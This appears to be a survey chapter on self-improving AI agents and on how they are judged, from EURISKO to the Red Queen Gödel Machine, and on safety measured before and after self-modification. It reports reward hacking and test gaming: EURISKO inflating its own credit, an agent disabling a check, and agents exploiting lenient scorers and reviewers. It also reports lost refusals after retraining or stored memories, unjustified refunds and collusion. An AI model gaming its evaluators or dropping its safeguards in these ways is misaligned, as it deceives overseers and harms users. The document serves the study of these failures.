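Starting from 24 problems solved out of 60, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 34, the Darwin Gödel Machine 32 and SICA 30, though SICA stopped improving partway through because of repeated errors. The two-problem difference between the Huxley-Gödel and Darwin Gödel Machines could easily be chance. The difference in computing time is more convincing, since the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231. In a longer run, Wang, Piękos and colleagues raised the score on all 500 SWE-bench Verified problems from 53.2% to 61.4%. The resulting agent also solved 40.1%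 of problems it had never seen, up from 34.8%.

They also prove a theorem that connects their system to the original Gödel machine. A clade's true value is the expected score of the best agent it will eventually produce, and a system with access to this value could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable and that proofs use no resources. The real system estimates the value from past tests, so the Gödel machine's guarantee does not apply to it.

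Scores have since risen substantially. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) solved 78.3% of the 60 SWE-bench problems and 93.3% of Polyglot. The Mendel Gödel Machine used a newer language model, however, so the gain isn't due to the method alone.

### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine improves itself by editing its own Python code, so there is no reason to expect progress on tasks outside coding to make it better at self-improvement. An agent that gets better at writing poetry, for example, doesn't get better at editing Python as a result. The system also depends on a handwritten prompt with instructions for o1 on how to look for improvements to a coding agent, and it can't edit that prompt.

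Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tried to remove both limits in *Hyperagents* (March 2026, revised November). A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent edits the program, including its own code. At the start, the meta agent is only a language model with a command line, a file editor and a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code. It can read the earlier agents and their results, but it must decide for itself what to change. The loop around it is almost the same as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, with an archive, a random choice of parent and a test for each child.

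On Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The more interesting tests were in paper review and robotics. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robotics, it writes a reward function that the researchers use to train a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised making the robot walk, and the final test was to make it raise its body as high as possible.

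Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran each method five times and compared the median test scores:

| Method | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, meta agent frozen | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, original | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

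The starting agent scored zero on paper review because it didn't give its answers in the required format. Flipping a coin would get about half of the decisions right, so part of the rise to 0.710 came from learning how to submit an answer. The hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine is a fairer comparison. The hyperagents' results were not significantly different from its results in either area, even though nobody had adapted the hyperagents by hand. In robotics, the hyperagents nearly always found reward functions that made the robot jump, while the hand-adapted system often found ones that only made it stand tall.

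### Moving a meta agent to a new task

If the meta agent has learned how to improve agents, its skill should carry over to a different kind of task. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took hyperagents from the paper-review and robotics runs and applied them to grading solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. They froze the meta agent, let it produce new task agents for 50 iterations, and measured how much the best one improved on the starting task agent.

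The original meta agent achieved a median improvement of 0.0, and the transferred hyperagents achieved 0.630. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine also achieved 0.0, although they had done well in their original areas. To find out which half of the hyperagent was responsible, the researchers also moved each half separately:

| | Original meta agent | Transferred meta agent |
|---|---|---|
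| Original task agent | 0.0 | 0.620 |
| Transferred task agent | 0.100 | 0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. The 0.100 result is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.560, but the intervals for the two results with a transferred meta agent never go below 0.540.

The transferred meta agents had built tools to track their work, including a log of scores and a file of notes, which are useful for almost any task. In one run, the notes showed that generation 55 judged papers with 63% accuracy but was too harsh, and that generation 66 was so lenient that it accepted 94% of papers and its accuracy fell to 52%. The meta agent responded by writing explicit criteria for rejection.

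However, some of the 0.63 may reflect fixing the answer format, which again made the original task agent start at zero. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let the whole hyperagent keep modifying itself for 200 iterations, the transferred version reached 0.640 and the original 0.610, which is not a significant difference. The experiment is good evidence that a meta agent can learn to make progress sooner on a new task, but it does not show that the transferred version ends up better or that improvement accelerates. In these experiments, improvement levelled off within a few hundred iterations.

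*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) credits the experiment with separating skill at a task from skill at producing better successors. It recommends comparing old and new improvers by the computing resources they use. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues counted iterations instead, but an evolved agent can make more language model calls per iteration.

### What each system can and cannot change

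| System | Editable | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | The improver | Language model, utility function, tasks |
| Gödel Agent | Its own running code | Language model, overall goal |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's prompts, tools and workflow | Language models, diagnosis prompt, archive rules, choice of parent, benchmark |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The coding agent's code | Language models, clade scoring, benchmark |
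| Hyperagents | Task agent and meta agent | Language model, task data, evaluator, number of iterations, choice of parent |

In a side experiment, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues relaxed one of these restrictions by letting hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents. The agents started with a random rule and soon reinvented standard methods for balancing promising options against untried ones. Their average test score was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the handwritten rule, but none of these differences was significant.

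The evaluator stayed fixed even then. The researchers say this was partly for safety, since an agent that could edit its evaluator could raise its score without doing better work. They also wanted stability, because scores from different runs are comparable only if the test stays the same. But they list the fixed evaluation as a limitation and suggest that future work could let hyperagents adapt it. The Red Queen Gödel Machine already does this partly, by evolving a reviewing agent together with the coding agent, as *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes.

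### What rising scores say about safety

These experiments were designed to measure task performance. Researchers would have to test successive versions for a safety property to find out whether it persists. STOP's count of removed restrictions comes closest to measuring safety, but it covered 10,000 separate edits to the first improver rather than successive versions. Zhang, Hu and colleagues monitored their agents and saw no harmful behaviour. They describe benchmark gains as "necessary but insufficient" indicators of progress.

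A fixed judge gives some protection, since its standard cannot drop. The archive also helps, because a faulty child doesn't overwrite its parent and people can go back to an earlier version.

But the judge protects only what it tests, and only on average. Hyperagents improved an existing grader of Olympiad solutions from 56.1% to 60.1% accuracy, mostly by recognising more of the partly correct answers, but the new grader was about six percentage points worse at recognising fully correct ones. If recognising fully correct answers had been a safety property, the change would still have counted as an improvement.

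Keeping the judge's code unchanged does not guarantee an honest result either. In one experiment by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, an agent earned a perfect score by disabling a check instead of fixing the fault it was meant to detect. The problem can also come from the benchmark itself. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) reports that a tampered benchmark led self-modifying agents to write insecure code on unrelated tasks, and that the effect persisted in later generations.

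Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest adding safety to the evaluation criteria, so that agents that become unsafe would reproduce less often. In their system, though, a low score only makes an agent less likely to be chosen as a parent, so an unsafe agent could still have descendants. They also suggest adding a part that the system cannot modify and that can halt the rest.

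## Experiments in which the judge changes too

Most of the agents in the previous section could not edit the test they faced. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat of Stanford University developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s, lacked that protection. It could rewrite its own rules and change the numbers that recorded how good each rule was.

### EURISKO and the rule that raised its own score

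EURISKO searched for new ideas in fields such as mathematics, chip design and war games. It stored each idea as a record with labelled slots. One slot, Worth, held a number from 0 to 1,000, and another held the name of the person or rule that created the idea. The program's rules of thumb were records of the same kind (Lenat, 1983, *EURISKO*), so a rule that modified ideas or adjusted their Worth could do the same to other rules.

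The method worked well on Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships. The Worth of energy guns started at 500 and fell to 100 after simulated battles showed that ships could carry enough armour to resist them. EURISKO's fleets won the American national tournament in 1981 and 1982. Many of its best ideas exploited loopholes in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced the number of crew to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, which left enough people after the first hit.

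A rule in EURISKO also exploited the system's scoring. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes a run in which Lenat noticed that the Worth of a newly discovered rule kept rising, although the rule did nothing useful. The rule searched for the new concepts with the highest Worth and wrote its own name into their creator slots, so EURISKO gave it credit for other rules' discoveries.

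The rule changed the records that EURISKO's credit-assignment procedure read, but not the procedure itself, so someone who inspected only the procedure would have found nothing wrong. Ring and Orseau later studied the same kind of tampering in ideal agents with a delusion box, but EURISKO was a working program. The tampering required no intention to cheat, because EURISKO generated many variants of its rules and favoured those with a high Worth, which gave an advantage to any variant that inflated its own Worth.

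Lenat caught the problem because he checked the program's work himself. About every 12 hours, he read through the results, deleted rules he considered invalid and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the 1981 win and EURISKO 40%. The program could also edit its main control loop, but Lenat writes that this "has always resulted in bugs".

### Language models that grade themselves

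In 2024 Weizhe Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models. After initial training on human examples, the model writes several answers to a prompt and grades them using a marking scheme. Training then makes answers like the highest-graded ones more likely, and the cycle repeats with the updated model. The same weights produce the answers and the grades, so each round of training also changes the judge. A follow-up from the same year, meta-rewarding, also had the model compare its gradings and train on the better ones.

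Neither loop checks the grades against an outside standard. If a self-rewarding model slightly overrates long answers, training will make its answers longer, and nothing in the loop corrects the preference. Meta-rewarding added a control for length when choosing training examples, but biases without such a control could still grow. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, write that later research documented drift in self-rewarding training, but the two papers they cite cover only parts of the problem. One found that language models recognise and favour their own writing when they act as judges. The other found that feedback loops can lead a model to exploit its objective even when its weights stay the same. These findings are good reason to expect drift, but they don't measure how far a self-rewarding model's standards move over many rounds.

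### Detecting a change in the judge

Suppose an agent's average score falls from 80% to 70%. The agent may have become worse, or its judge may have become stricter. The scores alone don't show which happened, and this matters even when nobody intends to change the judge. *Who Drifted* (2026) points out that a company may update the language model behind a judge without notice.

The remedy is an anchor, a fixed set of human labels or objective tests that the system cannot change. In *Who Drifted*, the judge regularly re-marks a randomly chosen anchor item along with its normal work. The items and their human labels never change, so a lasting change in the gap between the judge's marks and the labels must come from the judge. If the agent's scores drop by ten points and the judge's marks on the anchor drop by the same amount, the agent has probably not become worse.

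### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its judge

An anchor can also determine which judge is used, as in the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which Iacob and colleagues published in June 2026 and revised in October. The system is named after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that each species must keep adapting because its competitors do.

The system keeps an archive of workspaces. A workspace contains the code for task agents, such as a paper writer, and for judges, such as a paper reviewer. It also contains a meta agent that can edit all of this code, as in a hyperagent. The system chooses which workspace to build on by its descendants' results, like the Huxley-Gödel Machine. It changes the judge in four steps:

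1. **Freeze.** The search runs in stages called epochs. During an epoch, one frozen judge grades the work of every task agent.
2. **Challenge.** Meanwhile, the meta agents write new versions of the judge, and the system tests these challengers on the anchor. For paper reviewers, the anchor is a set of human-written papers with known accept or reject decisions.
3. **Replace.** At the end of the epoch, the challenger with the highest score replaces the frozen judge if it scored better. A tie keeps the old judge.
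4. **Erase.** The system deletes every result that depended on the old judge and recalculates each agent's standing from what remains.

The score in step 3 is a cautious estimate of a judge's accuracy. Given the judge's results so far, there is a 95% chance that its true accuracy is higher than the score. A reviewer that gets 9 out of 10 papers right scores about 64%, and one that gets 80 out of 100 right scores about 73%. The second reviewer ranks higher because its record is less likely to be due to luck.

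Step 4 prevents the system from mixing two standards. Suppose the old reviewer accepted nine of writer A's ten papers, and a stricter new one accepts four of writer B's ten. These numbers do not show which writer is better. The system discards A's nine acceptances but keeps the papers, so the new reviewer can mark them if the search returns to A. It also keeps results that no judge influenced, such as whether a program passes its tests. When Iacob and colleagues left out step 4, replacing the judge hardly changed the ranking of agents, so the new judge had little effect on the search.

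Each epoch ends roughly twice as far into the search as the one before. This keeps re-marking manageable, because the system re-marks at most twice as many results in total as there are evaluations in the search. If it re-marked everything after every evaluation, the total would grow with the square of the number of evaluations.

The theory behind the Huxley-Gödel Machine still applies within an epoch, because the standard is fixed, but not across epochs, because each new judge changes what the task agents are trying to achieve. The system can identify the best paper-writing agent of each epoch but not the best overall.

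### How much a replacement can lose

A replacement can make the judge worse if the system misestimates the candidates' scores. Let Q(e) be the score that judge e would get on the whole anchor, and b(e) the system's estimate of it. Suppose that every estimate is wrong by at most η. The new judge has the highest estimate, so:

```
Q(new)  ≥  b(new) − η       b(new) is at most η too high
        ≥  b(old) − η       the new judge has the higher estimate
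        ≥  Q(old) − 2η      b(old) is at most η too low
```

The loss is at most 2η, because the system may overrate the new judge by up to η and underrate the old one by the same amount.

Iacob and colleagues prove this for one replacement. Over many replacements, the possible loss depends on what happens to the estimates. Suppose first that the system estimates each judge's score once and keeps that number. Every replacement then has a higher estimate than the judge before it, so the estimate for the latest judge, eₙ, is higher than the estimate for the first, e₀. The same three lines apply directly to these two judges:

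```
Q(eₙ)  ≥  b(eₙ) − η  ≥  b(e₀) − η  ≥  Q(e₀) − 2η
```

A thousand replacements can then lose no more than one. But if the system makes new estimates at each comparison, a judge that won with an estimate that was too high may defend its place with one that is too low. Each replacement can lose another 2η, and the guarantee weakens to Q(eₙ) ≥ Q(e₀) − 2nη. Here is an example in which every estimate is within three points of the truth:

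| Replacement | Old judge, true score | Old judge, estimate | Challenger, true score | Challenger, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 77 | 75 | 78 |
| 2 | 75 | 72 | 70 | 73 |
| 3 | 70 | 67 | 65 | 68 |

The challenger has the higher estimate each time, but after three replacements the judge is 15 points worse. If the system had kept its estimates, it would not have made the second replacement, because the judge in use would still have had an estimate of 78, higher than the challenger's 73.

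Random errors would rarely all point in the harmful direction. A designer can also remove them by testing every candidate on the whole anchor, which makes η zero. Each replacement must then raise the true anchor score. With 100 equally weighted items, the score rises by at least one point each time, so there can be at most 100 replacements. If full testing is impractical, the designer could cap the total loss with an error budget that requires more accurate estimates at each replacement.

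The actual system falls between the two cases because it keeps old anchor results and adds new ones. Its estimates can change between comparisons, but they tend to become more accurate. In one coding run, the system replaced its reviewer eleven times using only eight different reviewers, so some must have returned after being replaced. That could not happen if the estimates and the criterion were both fixed. In this run the criterion changed as well, because the system also rewarded new reviewers for rejecting work that earlier ones had accepted.

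### Better coders, but not clearly because of better judges

The coding run used DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long software tasks. Iacob and colleagues compared the Red Queen Gödel Machine with a system that used the same search method but kept its judge fixed. Both started from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting. On tasks that neither system had seen, the Red Queen Gödel Machine's best coder solved 82.1%, and the fixed-judge system's best coder solved 75.0%. GPT-6 Astra in a simple scaffold averaged 68.8%.

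The coders solved 23 and 21 of these 28 tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. The Red Queen coder also led by two tasks at the medium reasoning setting and by one at the high setting. On Polyglot, the set of programming exercises from earlier experiments, the scores were 71.7% and 69.9%, a difference of three tasks out of 166, though the Red Queen search used fewer tokens.

Even if the gain on DeepSWE is real, better judging may not explain it. The search also ran the benchmark's own tests on the coders' work, and the reviewer only added a second opinion. Iacob and colleagues later compared the test results with the verdicts of the seven reviewers used in that run after the initial one, which they left out. The first six of these seven accepted between 82% and 100% of the code changes that failed the tests, so their verdicts gave the search almost no information. The winning coder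 appeared after only three of the eleven replacements, while one of these lenient reviewers was in use.

Shared code is a more plausible explanation. In this run, 83% of the accepted code changes affected parts that the coder and the reviewer both used, so an edit meant to improve one could help the other.

The seventh reviewer, which had by far the highest anchor score, accepted only 21% of the changes that failed the tests, but also only 35% of those that passed. Selection on the anchor had produced a better judge, though still a poor one. On code that earlier reviewers had also marked, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on good and bad code) was 64%, compared with 52% for the earlier reviewers and 50% for guessing.

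### Papers and proofs

Writing a paper has no objective test, so the search for a better writer depends entirely on the reviewer. In one experiment with a fixed reviewer, the writer learned to satisfy it so well that the reviewer accepted all 75 validation papers, after which its verdicts could no longer guide the search. Keeping a judge unchanged protects it from tampering but gives the agents unlimited time to learn its weaknesses.

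A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers from the best writer evolved with replacement, compared with 21.8% for the comparison system's writer. One of the reviewers had evolved in the same run as the best writer, but that writer still led when this reviewer was excluded, by about 44% to 26%. No person read the papers, so this is evidence that the writer appeals to AI reviewers in general, not necessarily that it writes better science.

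The panel also included a reviewer that the comparison system had selected for its accuracy on the anchor. This reviewer agreed with 88% of the real decisions on held-out human papers, the best result of any reviewer. But it accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. The anchor contained only human papers, so this bias could not lower the reviewer's score.

Iacob and colleagues corrected the bias with an adversarial objective. When the Red Queen system replaces a reviewer, it collects the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted. Half of each later candidate reviewer's score comes from accepting good human papers, a quarter from rejecting bad human papers, and a quarter from rejecting the collected AI papers. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and 29% to 31% of papers by the system's own writers. Its accuracy on human papers was 80%,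 compared with 84% for the system's best reviewer without the objective.

Nobody determined how many of the AI-written papers deserved acceptance, so similar acceptance rates do not show that the judgement was fair. The objective treats every paper in the collection as one to reject, even if the old reviewer was right about it. The objective also weakens the bound on losses, because the collection changes with each replacement. If a new collection can shift a judge's score by up to δ, the score can fall by as much as 2η + δ.

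The proof experiments had a similar structure, with one agent writing solutions to Olympiad problems and another grading them. A panel of three AI graders marked solutions to 20 problems from 0 to 7. The best evolved prover averaged 4.33, and a static prover that people had designed averaged 4.07. But one of the graders had evolved alongside the winning prover. Without that grader, the evolved prover averaged 4.03 and the static one 4.08, so the lead vanished. The share of solutions that received full marks shows where it came from:

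| Grader | Static prover | Evolved prover |
|---|---|---|
| ProofAutoGrader, an existing grader | 55% | 40% |
| Comparison system's grader | 55% | 45% |
| Grader that evolved with the prover | 55% | 60% |

The evolved grader may have recognised good proofs that the other two missed, since it agreed with human marks more often than they did. Or the prover may have learned to write proofs that this grader marks highly. Human marks for the same proofs would show which explanation is right, but Iacob and colleagues did not collect any. Without the disputed grader's marks, the evolved prover still scored higher than the comparison system's prover, which averaged 3.60, although 20 problems are too few for much confidence in that result.

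### An anchor with ten items

Human labels are expensive, so it matters how many an anchor needs. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used ten labels. Its system, Double Ratchet, simultaneously improves an agent's skills and the metric that scores them. The metric combines small detectors, each for one kind of fault, so people can read it, unlike a language model's judgement.

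The search favours combinations that agree with the ten reference items and with a consensus over many unlabelled outputs. The researchers then check the metric against a second anchor that the search does not use. This check is important because ten items are so few. If the labels were "good" and "bad", one random metric in 1,024 would match all ten, and a long search could easily find one.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried the system on programming, database queries and report writing. With the evolved metric, the agent improved 88% to 110% as much as it did with correct answers or the best available marking scheme.

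Removing the safeguards that tie the metric to the anchor made the metric collapse into an empty detector, as the toy program's judge did when it started returning true for everything. Removing the procedure that adds, revises and retires detectors did not cause this collapse. This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that the anchor itself prevents the collapse.

The anchor did not prevent every failure. In report writing, the agent's skills came to exploit the marking scheme. A separate judge outside the loop detected this, and adding one detector fixed the problem. Afterwards, a judge with knowledge of the task preferred the new reports to the original agent's in 77% of the pairs where it chose a winner.

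### A protected judge that people must approve

A more cautious design lets the system propose new judges but not install them. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent with two parts, a genome and a kernel. The genome contains everything the agent may change, including its prompts, tools and method for improving itself. The agent cannot write to the kernel, which contains the scoring programs, the hidden test data and the gate for changes to the genome. Any new judge the agent proposes stays inactive until a person approves it.

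This stopped agents from editing their grades, but it could not make the grading correct. Agents exploited lenient scoring programs four times, usually within one round of work. One task was to build the smallest neural network that could add ten-digit numbers, with the number of adjustable parameters as the score. An agent got the count down to one by turning four other parameters into constants in the program's code, where the scorer didn't count them. Two verifiers written by the human operator remained exploitable for a full round before the operator fixed them. In two of the four incidents, the agents had described the loophole in their own notes, so reading the notes would have been an easy way to find it.

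The gate for changes to the genome rejects a version that scores more than 0.03 lower than the current one or costs more than 1.5 times as much to run. It refers any gain above 0.3 to a person. Because the gate compares each new version only with the current one, small losses could build up, as they can with new estimates for each judge. The gate evaluated only one change that the system had derived from its own experience, which is too few to show such a buildup. That change raised the score from 0.927 to 0.944 but doubled the cost, so the gate rejected it.

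Ganesan also tested an autonomous mode in which three automatic checks replace the person who approves new judges. The kernel runs the judge on examples with known answers. Another agent then tries to get invalid solutions past the judge. After the search, a third agent checks the final result without seeing the judge. In the first of three runs, the agent testing the judge with invalid solutions discovered that the record the system was trying to beat was out of date. Without that check, the system would have reported an already public result as its own discovery.

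All three checks missed a fault in the second run. The goal was to sort 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, but the agent that wrote the judge had entered the scoring range backwards:

| Comparisons in a valid solution | Score |
|---|---|
| 186, a known but longer solution | 1.00 |
| 180, the existing record | 0.45 |
| 179, a new record | 0.36 |

The judge correctly recognised valid solutions but ranked them in the wrong order. If an agent had found a solution with 179 comparisons, the system would have treated it as a step backwards and never reported it. The checks tested only whether the judge accepted the right solutions. Ganesan recommends also testing whether better examples get higher scores. The human operator had made the same mistake on another task, so human approval might not have caught it.

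### Whether an anchored judge is fully meta-circular

These systems differ in how much of their own judging they can change:

| System | What it can change | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | The Worth of its rules and the records behind it | Lenat's regular inspections |
| Self-rewarding models | The weights that do the grading | The marking scheme and training method |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | The judge's code and instructions | The anchor, the replacement procedure, the language model |
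| Double Ratchet | The metric | The reference items and the held-out anchor |
| Infinity Machine | Only proposals for new judges | The kernel and the approval procedure |

An anchored judge is therefore only partly meta-circular. The system can rewrite the program that grades its work, but a fixed procedure checks each new version against a fixed set of labels before it can replace the old one. In the toy program, `judge` would be editable, but `step` would test each new judge on labelled examples before installing it.

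In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, the current judge's assessment of a challenger has no effect on the comparison, whereas in the Gödel machine the current judge approves its own successor. A lenient judge therefore can't use its position to install an even more lenient one, and its faults last only until a better challenger appears. The judge still has some indirect influence, because its grades help determine which workspaces the system builds on and therefore which challengers exist.

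Milawa was similar in that every new proof checker had to meet a standard set by the first. But Milawa's proofs covered every possible input, whereas an anchor covers perhaps a hundred.

A designer could make the anchor editable too, but something would have to approve changes to it. If a person or another fixed test decides, part of the judging still lies outside the system. If the current judge decides, a lenient judge could approve labels that favour it, leaving the system as exposed as EURISKO was between Lenat's visits.

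### Cases that the anchor does not cover

Two judges that give the same verdicts on every anchor item get the same score, however much they differ elsewhere. The bounds on losses apply only to this score. Each new judge can score higher on the anchor than the previous one and still be worse at something the anchor leaves out, as the bias towards AI-written papers shows.

More labels help with cases that resemble those already labeled. If a judge gets 100 randomly chosen items right, we can be 95% confident that it errs on fewer than about 3% of similar items. That calculation fails if the system selected the judge for its score on those same items, which is why a held-out anchor is useful. It also doesn't cover new kinds of items, which agents are likely to produce as they keep improving. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a biased anchor lets judges drift, while a good one confines them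 to the distinctions already present in its labels.

Some tasks supply new labels without human effort. In one of Ganesan's experiments, agents searched telescope data for planets, and the hidden test was whether a repeating signal they had found also appeared in later observations. Safety properties seldom have such a test. The Red Queen Gödel Machine's anchors are decisions about papers, grades for proofs, and accepted or rejected code. If none of that code deletes files outside its folder, a reviewer could stop detecting programs that do, and its score would not drop.

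## Safety measured before and after self-modification

The most direct way to find out whether safety persists is to run the same safety test on an agent before and after it changes itself, and preferably also on a copy that did the same work without changing. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested agents before and after they changed their weights, memories or workflows, and found that the later versions were consistently less safe.

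Such a fall can have at least three causes, and each needs a different remedy:

- **Forgetting.** Retraining can overwrite a safe behaviour that the new training data never exercises.
- **Selection for score alone.** Unsafe behaviour may earn a higher score, so the system comes to prefer it.
- **An untested property.** Safe and unsafe versions may earn the same score because the judge does not test for the difference, as with the toy program that misbehaved only on accented filenames.

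### Retrained weights

SEAgent is an agent that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. A second program sets it harder tasks as it improves, and the agent retrains its weights on the results. Shao and colleagues compared the original model with the retrained one on RiOSWorld, a benchmark of risky computer tasks, using 140 of its 492 tasks. Fixed rules determined whether the agent had completed the unsafe action. The overall rate rose from 39.5% to 55.3%, but the categories differed widely:

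| Type of task | Unsafe completions before | Unsafe completions after |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | 18.2% | 71.4% |
| Multimedia | 60.0% | 91.7% |
| Code | 68.2% | 77.3% |
| Social media | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Recaptcha | 44.4% | 12.5% |
| All ten types | 39.5% | 55.3% |

In one task, the user asked the agent to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten people on social media. The original agent refused, but the retrained agent opened an image editor and started the task.

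These figures come from Shao and colleagues' safety tests, not from the paper by Zeyi Sun and colleagues that introduced SEAgent. Neither total corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 140, so some attempts apparently went unscored, and the two versions may not have been tested on exactly the same tasks. The rise is probably too large to be due to chance, but it comes from one retrained model.

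Shao and colleagues also tested four models trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe answers fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. Two of the models specialised in code, and their refusal rates for requests to write malicious programs fell from 31.3% to 0.6% for the smaller model and from 32.5% to 5.0% for the larger. When the researchers repeated the training and tested the model every ten steps, safety declined gradually over the 200 steps.

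Forgetting is the most likely explanation, because safety fell even when the self-generated problems contained nothing harmful. But the studies had no comparison model retrained for the same time on data chosen by people. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which ordinary training on harmless data also weakened a model's safety. The damage may therefore come from retraining in general, whoever chooses the data. A short round of safety training afterwards repaired some of it, raising one model's HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original 64.0%.

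### Memories and workflows

SE-Agent, a different system with a similar name, does not change its weights. It solves programming problems, summarises what worked, and adds the summaries to its later prompts. Shao and colleagues ran it for three rounds on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, then asked it for 160 malicious programs. The model refused 99.4% of these requests without the stored summaries and 54.4% with them, while its rate of successful harmful answers rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

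The model could still refuse, since deleting the memories would restore the original agent. Telling it to treat the memories as reference material and decide for itself raised the refusal rate to 66.9%. The prompt containing the memories also encouraged the model to learn from past successes. Shao and colleagues did not try the same prompt with irrelevant memories, so it isn't clear how much of the change came from the memories' content.

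Selection for score is easier to see in a simulated customer-service agent that remembered how customers had rated its answers. Its safety was stable for the first 50 rounds. Between rounds 50 and 60, it received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and then began offering other unjustified refunds. An evaluation covering only the first 50 rounds would not have detected this change.

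In a more controlled version, Shao and colleagues wrote the memories by hand for 40 cases. Leading models acted against the interests of the user or the company in more than 60% of cases with these memories, but never did so without them. Memories can therefore cause the behaviour, but this experiment doesn't establish how often agents collect such memories in ordinary use.

Changes to a workflow can make it less safe even when every part looks harmless. AFlow, a system that searches for better ways to arrange calls to a language model, started with a single call. After 20 rounds of optimisation on coding problems, its workflow made three separate attempts and then picked the best. Refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful harmful answers rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

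A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose each attempt has a 36.3% chance of refusing, independently of the others, and the last step always prefers a program to a refusal. The whole workflow then refuses only when all three attempts do:

```
0.363 × 0.363 × 0.363  =  0.048, or 4.8%
```

This is close to the measured 5.6%, although attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent. The language model need not have become any less cautious. The last step also favoured detail, and in one case it chose a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message.

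Shao and colleagues' tests of tools include no baseline from before self-modification. Agents created and then reused tools unsafely in about 65% of cases, a rate that reflects careless programming more than a loss of safety.

### When breaking the rule pays

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of experience by putting an agent's past results into its prompt and varying what those results rewarded, while keeping the model's weights fixed. In one experiment, they first trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use a coding tool on hard mathematics problems. They used the standard methods DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and GRPO, which rewards answers that score above the model's other attempts.

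Using the tool cost 0.7 points and reasoning without it cost 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. On an easy problem that the model could solve either way, skipping the tool earned 1.0 instead of 0.5. On a hard problem, the tool was worth its extra 0.5 points if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. The researchers showed each model up to five easy problems and then tested it on hard ones:

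| Model | Tool use, no easy problems | Tool use, five easy problems | Accuracy, no easy problems | Accuracy, five easy problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

A few easy problems eliminated the benefit of the extra training. However, skipping a useful tool is closer to poor judgement than to a safety violation, and the models' conclusion was correct for the problems they had seen.

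Another experiment, closer to a safety test, had eight copies of a model each decide whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded, but if too few did, colluders lost 20% and the other agents kept what they had. When success required four colluders, 76.8% of the untrained agents colluded at first, compared with 57.1% after DPO and 35.7% after GRPO. Collusion then increased over three rounds as the agents saw it succeed.

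When success required six or eight colluders, early attempts failed and collusion declined, often to nearly zero. The agents learned from experience in the same way in both cases, so what they learned depended on whether breaking the rule benefited them.

The effects of training sometimes lasted better. In a bargaining game, agents had to push a number up or down depending on their assigned role. Untrained agents abandoned their roles more often as the game went on, while those trained with DPO rarely did in any of the six rounds.

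### When an old test no longer covers the danger

A change can also be safe when the judge approves it and become unsafe later. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied programs that check whether a user has permission before each protected action. Language models repeatedly edited the programs to make them more efficient. A common edit was to store the granted permission and check again only if the version number of the user's access token changed. This passed every test because, at that stage, a change in permission always changed the version number.

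After four rounds of editing, the researchers introduced delegated permission, which someone else could withdraw without changing the version number. Programs that relied on the version number kept acting after their permission was withdrawn. The original program still worked because it checked permission every time.

Of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol optimised, 22 became unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended instead to fail by not doing permitted work, and Qwen3 Coder's remained correct.

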